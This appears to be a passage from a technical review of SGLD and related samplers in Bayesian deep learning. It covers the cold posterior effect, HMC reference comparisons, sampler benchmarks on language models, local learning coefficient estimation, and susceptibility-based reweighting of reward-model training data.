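With ε = 4 × 10⁻⁹, the chain has the correct variance 1/A at T ≈ 0.9, because gradient noise increases the variance and a lower temperature compensates. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* reports a similar effect for variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. In a Gaussian model, a suitable temperature below 1 recovers the exact posterior's predictions. A best temperature below 1 can therefore result from approximation error.

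The prior was another possible cause of the effect. Wenzel and colleagues gave every weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1. Networks drawn from this prior tend to assign nearly all images to the same few classes, which does not match what people believe about photographs. But changing the variance did not remove the effect, and the effect grew stronger in deeper and wider networks.

The likelihood was the remaining possible explanation. Image classifiers usually train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture (data augmentation), but the likelihood counts each picture only once. The copies carry some extra information, so a sharper posterior may be reasonable. An experiment without such techniques still showed a cold posterior effect, though Wenzel and colleagues called the result slightly inconclusive.

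### Comparison with long HMC runs

To find out what the posterior predicts, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC with the full dataset and the accept-reject test on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They used 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without augmentation and a version of ResNet-20 without batch normalisation, which makes the likelihood of one image depend on others. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps. Three chains produced 720 samples in over 60 million epochs.

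A standard diagnostic showed that, for 91% of the predicted probabilities, one chain varied about as much as all three pooled. Some weights failed the same diagnostic badly. The runs are therefore a good reference for predictions but a weaker one for the distribution of the weights.

The table below gives the results at T = 1. "Agreement" is the share of test images on which a method and HMC predict the same class, and "total variation" is the average distance, from 0 to 1, between their predicted probabilities. HMC's own scores compare one chain with the other two. The deep ensemble averages the predictions of 50 networks trained separately from different random starts.

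| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 |
| SGHMC | 89.4 | 92.0 | 0.109 | 78.2 |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 |
| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.5 | 91.0 | 0.111 | 73.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 |
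| Variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 |
| Single SGD network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 |

SGLD comes within 0.3 points of HMC's accuracy but picks a different class from HMC on 8.5% of the images, while HMC chains differ from each other on 6%. Its predictions are about as close to HMC's as those of the deep ensemble, which is not designed to sample from the posterior. (The paper's text says the ensemble is closer on total variation, but its table shows SGLD slightly closer.) High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a method samples faithfully from the posterior.

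SGLD beats the HMC reference by eight points on test images corrupted by noise or other damage. The cyclical sampler, which matches HMC best, does worse on them than plain SGLD. Whatever separates SGLD from the posterior therefore helped it on these images, contrary to the usual assumption that a better approximation is more useful.

Gradient noise is one likely source of the separation. The SGLD run used batches of 80 and a constant step size of 10⁻⁶. If this step size is ε in Welling and Teh's notation, the ratio α in their sampling threshold is about five times the largest eigenvalue of the score covariance, so α would be below 0.1 only if that eigenvalue were below about 0.02. With a larger eigenvalue, SGLD would be expected to resemble SGD, as Brosse and colleagues proved it does for simpler models.

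Izmailov and colleagues tested out-of-distribution detection by treating low confidence as a sign that an image was unfamiliar. HMC reached an AUC of 0.857 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs, and 0.881 on photographs of house numbers. The deep ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A specialised detector scored higher, with 0.882 and 0.991, so averaging over the posterior is not the strongest way to detect unfamiliar images. The comparison did not include SGLD.

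They also disputed the cold posterior effect. With HMC on IMDB, T = 1 gave better accuracy and log-likelihood than any other temperature they tried. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared, and they concluded that it was largely an artefact of augmentation. Augmentation explains the image results better than the text results, because Wenzel and colleagues' text network already had a proper likelihood. The two IMDB studies used different samplers and different prior variances, 1 in one and 1/40 in the other.

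### Where the dispute stands

No single explanation of the cold posterior effect is generally accepted. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reviews another candidate, data curation. Dataset builders discard images whose labels are in doubt, so the remaining labels are stronger evidence than the likelihood assumes. Curation accounts for only part of the effect. Data-dependent priors seem to weaken the effect in small models and strengthen it in large ones.

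By 2026 the likelihood was the leading suspected cause of the cold posterior effect in image classification. *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026) attributes much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and argues that there is no reason to fault the posterior as a target. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) is more cautious, citing work from 2022 in which the effect depended on the architecture and was not always explained by augmentation. The effect also appears outside image classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), a Bayesian agent learning small video games scored higher at lower temperatures, over five temperatures and 50 random seeds.

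The choice of temperature remains unsettled. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) samples at T = 1 without data augmentation and at T = 0.01 with it. Good predictions at T = 0.01 are evidence that the ensemble is useful, but they don't show how well the same sampler would represent the posterior at T = 1.

### Small batches and newer samplers

Current work has mostly turned to the gradient noise itself. Mensch and colleagues, with Welling among them, replace SGLD's Gaussian jump with a step of fixed length. Each parameter moves up or down by exactly √ε, and the gradient only tilts the odds:

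$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{4}\,\hat g$$

The average move is εĝ/2, as in SGLD. With ε = 0.01 and a gradient of 4, the probability of moving up is 0.6. An unusually large minibatch gradient of 1,000 would move SGLD by 5, while the lattice walk still moves by 0.1. For a gradient this large, the formula would give a probability above 1, so the implementation caps it, which may introduce bias. They also tested a simpler fix, clipped SGLD, which limits the gradient part of each parameter's move to √ε and then adds the usual noise.

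One test compared samples with the exact posterior of a linear regression with 20 parameters and 1,000 data points. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions but was about 0.055 here even for exact samples. At the larger of two step sizes and a batch size of 8, it was 19.9 for SGLD, 18.2 for clipped SGLD and 6.1 for the lattice walk. All three were far from the posterior, though the lattice walk was the closest. With the smaller step size and a batch size of 128, SGLD and the lattice walk both reached 0.054.

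On a logistic regression with 31 parameters, SGLD's samples diverged completely at the largest step size with batches of one or two, while the lattice walk and clipped SGLD remained stable. But at the middle step size with batches of 8 or more, SGLD came closest to the reference. With batches of 16, its divergence was 0.50, against 0.94 for the lattice walk and 1.24 for clipped SGLD. Bounding the steps improves stability, but it can reduce accuracy where SGLD is already stable.

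Their language-model test used OPT, a model with 350 million parameters, to turn IMDB reviews into fixed lists of numbers. The samplers drew only the parameters of a small two-layer classifier applied to these lists. With small batches, SGLD lost accuracy and log-likelihood, while clipped SGLD and the lattice walk stayed steady. At a step size 20 times larger, where SGLD was unstable, the lattice walk had better log-likelihood and calibration than clipped SGLD but similar accuracy. The test shows that small batches harm predictions in a realistic task, though it did not sample the language model's own weights.

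Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, try to sample using minibatch gradient noise instead of injected noise. In microcanonical dynamics, the parameters move at constant speed and the gradient changes only their direction, which the minibatch noise randomises. This works if the noise is equally strong in every direction, but in a network it rarely is. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with uneven noise, the simple version had a squared bias of 0.245, worse than SGLD's 0.184. Rescaling each parameter by the estimated size of its gradient noise cut the bias to 0.038. Large networks also needed a safeguard that undoes steps with unusually large numerical errors.

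On CIFAR-10, with a network of 11 million parameters, ensembles from the new sampler reached 91.4% accuracy and a test log-likelihood of −0.260. Cyclical SGLD reached 91.4% and −0.258, and a deep ensemble 90.0% and −0.303. On a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, the new sampler reached 77.3% and −0.771, compared with 76.4% and −0.782 for cyclical SGLD and 76.9% and −0.986 for the deep ensemble. The older cyclical method is therefore still competitive, and both samplers improve on deep ensembles most clearly in log-likelihood.

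### Language models

Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison on language models in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on science questions with four possible answers, and a related vision-language model on yes/no questions about medical scans. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest, so the posterior covers only those added parameters. The rival methods came from *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark by Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in which a deep ensemble is ten separately trained sets of LoRA parameters.

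The table gives averages over four random seeds. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the posterior around the trained parameters, and temperature scaling adjusts an ordinary network's confidence with a single number.

| Method | Science: accuracy (%) | Science: NLL | Science: calibration error | Scans: accuracy (%) | Scans: NLL | Scans: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 0.617 | 0.070 | 89.2 | 1.070 | 0.103 |
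| Temperature scaling | 91.4 | 0.293 | 0.031 | 89.2 | 0.278 | 0.036 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.6 | 0.459 | 0.058 | 90.0 | 0.660 | 0.084 |
| Laplace approximation | 91.9 | 0.317 | 0.093 | 89.4 | 0.283 | 0.066 |
| SGLD | 86.7 | 0.370 | 0.045 | 89.9 | 0.289 | 0.059 |
| Robust variant of SGLD | 92.1 | 0.264 | 0.030 | 90.6 | 0.254 | 0.051 |

Plain SGLD beats the deep ensemble on log-likelihood and calibration in both tasks, but it loses about five points of accuracy on the science questions. That loss is real, because the sampling error of an accuracy near 90% is about 1.3 points with 500 test questions. The differences among the methods above 91% could be due to chance. Temperature scaling, which needs no sampling, beats plain SGLD on every measure for the science questions.

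The robust variant guards against extreme gradients by taking a kind of median of three minibatch gradients and adding a clipped correction from a fourth. Sahin and colleagues had reason to expect such extremes because, with batches of four, the gradient errors looked like draws from a distribution with infinite variance and grew with distance from the final parameters. Neither of Paulin and Whalley's bounds covers such noise.

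Sahin and colleagues prove convergence guarantees for a robust sampler whose step size follows a specific rule. For the language models, they replaced that rule with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and added Gaussian noise after each update. Their theorems therefore do not cover the method that gave the best predictions in the table. Nobody can yet check how closely the method's samples match the posterior they are meant to represent, because there is no reference posterior for a network of this size.

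## Measuring the loss surface around trained networks

In singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate minima, researchers use SGLD to measure the shape of the loss surface around a trained network. They start the sampler at the trained weights, keep it nearby, and estimate the shape from the losses along its path. The samples have to represent only the part of the posterior near those weights, and for a few kinds of network researchers can compare the estimate with an exact answer.

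### Volume and degeneracy

Take a minimum θ* of the expected loss L, and consider all nearby parameters whose loss exceeds L(θ*) by less than a small tolerance τ. Let V(τ) be the volume they fill. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent λ in

$$V(\tau) \approx c\,\tau^{\lambda}\,(-\log \tau)^{m-1}$$

where c is a constant and m a whole number. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume is simply proportional to τ^λ.

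For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below a tolerance τ is a disc of radius √τ. Its area is proportional to τ, so the LLC is 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the region is a cross with arms along both axes, and its area within a fixed box shrinks only as τ^(1/4), so the LLC is ¼. Reducing τ by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the disc's area by the same factor but the cross's area by a factor of only about 10.

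At an ordinary minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, the LLC is d/2, where d is the number of parameters. The LLC is lower at degenerate minima. A smooth, invertible change of variables can change the curvature but not the LLC. For example, doubling the weights of one layer in a ReLU network and halving those of the next changes the curvatures but leaves the network's function and LLC the same.

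### From sampled losses to an estimate

Nobody can measure such volumes directly in millions of dimensions, but the average loss of posterior samples reveals the exponent. In a tempered posterior with N data points, the weight of a parameter falls as e^(−Nβτ) with its excess loss τ. The volume available at that excess grows as τ^(λ−1). The product of the two is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(Nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by Nβ gives λ. This is the estimator of Lau and colleagues:

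$$\hat\lambda = N\beta\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\theta_t) - L(\theta^*)\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log N}$$

Here L is the average loss on the training data, θ₁, …, θ_T are the samples, and N is the dataset size, which papers in this field write as n. At β = 1, random differences between the training loss and the expected loss would be about as large as the excess being measured. Setting β to 1/log N flattens the posterior, which makes the excess large relative to these differences.

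SGLD supplies the samples, starting at the trained parameters θ*:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left[N\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta_t) + \gamma(\theta_t - \theta^*)\right] + \eta_t$$

The γ term comes from a Gaussian prior centred on θ*. It pulls the chain back towards the trained network, and γ is the localisation strength.

Watanabe proved that the estimator is unbiased for large datasets if the samples come from a bounded region. The proof does not cover a Gaussian tether, which does not confine the samples to such a region. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the tethered version recovers the same exponent under suitable conditions on γ, which they leave for future work.

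A loss with one parameter shows why those conditions matter. Let the loss be hθ²/2, with curvature h and the trained value at zero. The true LLC is ½ for any positive h. The tethered posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(Nβh + γ), so exact sampling gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N\beta h}{N\beta h+\gamma}$$

For N = 100,000, Nβ is about 8,686. With γ = 100, the estimate is 0.494 at h = 1 but only 0.04 at h = 0.001. Even with a perfect sampler, the tether removes almost all of the weakly curved direction's contribution. In a network with many directions, the estimate mostly reflects directions with curvature well above γ/(Nβ), which is about 0.01 in this example.

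### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks have known exact LLCs, and they are a demanding test because the usual convergence guarantees for SGLD fail for them. Lau and colleagues randomly generated several hundred of these networks, with between about 1,000 and 100 million parameters, and ran SGLD for 10,000 to 50,000 steps on each. They kept γ at 1 and lowered the step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest. The estimates closely matched the theoretical values across all network sizes, both at a known perfect solution and at a solution found by SGD, although some runs diverged.

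The theoretical values came from a formula by the mathematician Miki Aoyagi, which gives the smallest LLC among all of a network's perfect solutions. Lau and colleagues, however, used it for solutions picked at random, where the true LLC may be higher. They acknowledged this but expected the difference to be small. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the formula gives only a lower bound at such points. An estimate that matched it could therefore still have been too low.

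Hitchcock and Hoogland built their own benchmark from solutions whose LLC is known exactly. Some are the most degenerate solutions of their network, for which Aoyagi's formula is exact. The others are less degenerate and more typical. Finding their LLC requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited those networks to about 10,000 parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested plain SGLD, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, a version modelled on the Adam optimiser, SGHMC, and SGNHT, a relative of SGHMC that adjusts its friction automatically. They ran each method for 50,000 steps per network and used only the last tenth of the steps for the estimate.

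Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size at the most degenerate points of networks with 10 million parameters. However, a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less from network to network. The pattern was similar in the other size classes, though less clear at 100,000 parameters.

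Results on small networks are more mixed. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones, and a larger step size mainly produced more failed runs. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD systematically overestimated the LLC at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain why. The two momentum methods did best overall. The case for preconditioning therefore rests on results from larger networks, where it has been feasible to test only the most degenerate points.

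Preconditioning also makes failure easier to notice. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version of SGLD returned absurdly high estimates or none at all. In a small language model with four attention layers, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without warning.

Even a perfect score on this benchmark would leave some doubt about other networks, because deep linear networks lack one kind of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. In general, half that number is only an upper limit on the LLC. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has one such direction at most points of its zero set, which would suggest an LLC of ½, but its LLC at the origin is ¼.

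### How the settings shape an estimate

Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10. A stronger tether drowns out the gradient of the loss, while a weaker one may let the chain wander to a region with lower loss than the starting point, which makes the estimate negative. They consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not spread out in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical error pushes the estimate up or makes the chain diverge. As a guide, they suggest a step size at which a Metropolis–Hastings test would accept 90 to 95% of the moves. (The paper then advises a larger step when acceptance falls below this range, which is the wrong way round.)

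Gradient noise, the main source of bias in ordinary posterior sampling, should matter less in this use of SGLD because tempering replaces N with Nβ in the sampling threshold α. Lau and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments used 50,000 images, batches of 2,048 and a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷. With these settings, α is about 117 times smaller than it would be at β = 1, and roughly 0.0005 times the largest eigenvalue of the score covariance. Lau and colleagues also report that SGLD was as accurate as a full-gradient sampler on a small ReLU network.

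The length of the run is a more serious limit. In the one-parameter example, a chain that starts at the minimum and takes t small steps with exact gradients gives

$$\hat\lambda_t \approx \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N\beta h}{N\beta h+\gamma}\left(1-e^{-\varepsilon(N\beta h+\gamma)t}\right)$$

The CIFAR-10 runs used γ = 1 and up to 3,000 steps. With those settings, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.47 by the end of the run, close to the true ½. A direction with curvature 0.01 contributes only 0.014, although the tether alone would have allowed 0.49. The short run, rather than γ, limits how far the chain explores. A loss still rising at the end of the run is a sign of this problem, and Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow rise can mean a large underestimate.

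Checkpoints from the middle of training add another difficulty because they are usually not minima. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, derives the estimate for a linear loss with gradient g, which in the notation used here is −(Nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With Nβ = 8,686 and γ = 100, a gradient of length 0.01 gives an estimate of −75. The estimate depends on γ even though the surface has no curvature, so Cai treats the width of the tether as part of what the estimate measures.

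Cai's alternative uses the variance of the loss along the chain, which needs no reference value L(θ*). A slope in the loss surface still affects this variance, and minibatch noise in the measured losses inflates it. Cai estimates the noise by evaluating the same parameters on several batches, then subtracts it. In five training runs of a small network on handwritten digits, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. The uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every run, but the corrected variance reached a low point in mid-training and then rose.

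These dependencies are the main reason to compare only relative values. The true LLC is unknown for most networks, so Lau and colleagues keep the sampler's settings fixed and compare estimates between models that differ in one respect. Hitchcock and Hoogland's results give this approach some support, since the RMSProp and Adam versions of SGLD ranked networks correctly by LLC at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values.

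Even with fixed settings, the estimate may fall because the surface has become less curved, without becoming more degenerate. In the one-parameter example, reducing the curvature from 1 to 0.001 would lower the estimate from 0.494 to 0.04, while the true LLC would stay at ½.

### Estimates over training

Lau and colleagues compared LLC estimates to study implicit regularisation, the tendency of some optimiser settings to favour simpler solutions without an explicit penalty. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and varied the learning rate, batch size or momentum of SGD, with five random seeds for each setting. Most runs reached a training loss near zero, but their LLC estimates differed. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. An explicit penalty on large weights also lowered the estimates. Since the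 sampler's settings were the same within each comparison, the ordering of the estimates is more trustworthy than their values. However, because the sampling runs were short, it is unclear how much of the ordering reflects degeneracy and how much reflects ordinary curvature.

Other researchers follow a single network through training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues did this for small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025). They used changes in the LLC curve to divide training into stages, which corresponded to new linguistic abilities.

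Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied grokking, a more sudden change in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. They trained two-layer networks with squared activations to add numbers modulo a prime p, and derived an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical solution with K hidden units. The final LLC estimates grew linearly with both K and p, consistent with the formula. This supports using the estimates to compare networks more than it supports their absolute values.

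Across 100 runs with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the LLC estimate rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on unseen sums climbed, although the estimator used only training data. The trace of the Hessian, the sum of the ordinary curvatures, followed almost the same path until the end of the transition, so it would have detected the change about as well. After that, the LLC estimate kept falling while the trace rose, so the estimate was not simply tracking total curvature.

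The LLC describes the geometry of the loss at a chosen point, however the network got there, and SGLD is used only afterwards, to measure it. The measurement therefore withstands the common objection that Bayesian theory can explain little about trained networks because SGD does not sample from a Bayesian posterior. The objection does apply to explanations of training. In Bayesian learning, the posterior favours regions with a low LLC when their losses are comparable, but Lau and colleagues only suspect that the same holds for SGD. Cullen and colleagues also treat the geometry and the motion of SGD as separate questions, and consider a full theoretical link between them an open problem.

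A low LLC does not necessarily mean a simple function either. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w whose output is w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is ½ when f₁ is the true function and 1/16 when f₂ is, so the more complicated function has the lower LLC. They find the example contrived and suspect that real networks behave differently, but they have no proof.

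### Using the samples to change the training data

Samples from around a trained network carry more information than their average loss. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used them to correct a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers during its training. Reward models tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias by pairing right and wrong answers in various styles. In its Easy split the right answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal the styles match, and in Hard the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

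Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, on 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then ran RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD around the result and recorded two kinds of loss at each sample: the loss φ on each benchmark split and the loss ℓ_j on each training pair j. The susceptibility of φ to pair j is a covariance over the samples:

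$$\hat\chi_j(\phi) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\right]$$

If samples that do badly on pair j also tend to do badly on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The method finds the smallest change s in the pairs' weights that would, to first order, raise the Easy loss and lower the other two in chosen proportions. Pair j then gets the weight 1 + αs_j, where α sets the strength of the change. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then retrained the reward model from scratch.

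The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds. The finer target in the last row treats five subject areas separately. Wang and colleagues consulted a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, when choosing their settings.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
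| Reweighted, finer target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the simpler target, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 ± 1.2 points, while Easy fell by 14.0 and the overall score fell by 0.4. The model relied less on style but did not judge answers better overall. RM-Bench also supplied the losses that defined the target, so the result shows that the method can move scores on a chosen benchmark in a chosen direction.

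Wang and colleagues measured the gain after retraining, so it would hold even if the sampling were not faithful. Faithful sampling matters for the explanation that the covariances describe the posterior around the trained network, and they say that the relationship between their samples and this posterior is "not under good theoretical control". The changes in weight were also far too large for a first-order calculation to be reliable, so they regard the covariances as giving a useful direction rather than an exact prescription.

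A direction can be useful despite considerable sampling error. If every covariance were too large by the same factor, the changes in weight would be too small by that factor, and tuning α would compensate. The weights also worked on other models. Without new sampling, they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, though only by 2.8 ± 1.6 on Llama 3.1 8B. They therefore seem to capture something about the data rather than chance effects of one SGLD run. They also do more than penalise length. In a single run, weights of similar size based only on word counts raised Hard accuracy by 30 points but lowered Easy by 41 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4.

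The sampler's settings suggest that degenerate geometry may contribute little to the gain. Wang and colleagues used Nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, so a direction would need a curvature of about 167 before the loss constrained the chain as strongly as the tether did. Few of the nine billion directions are likely to have curvature that high. In the others, the samples should form a nearly round Gaussian cloud, where the covariance of two losses is, to first order, the dot product of their gradients divided by γ. Weights computed directly from gradients at the trained point might then work about as well, without the roughly 2,000 GPU-hours that the susceptibilities took. Wang and colleagues did not make that comparison or try another sampler, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from SGLD.
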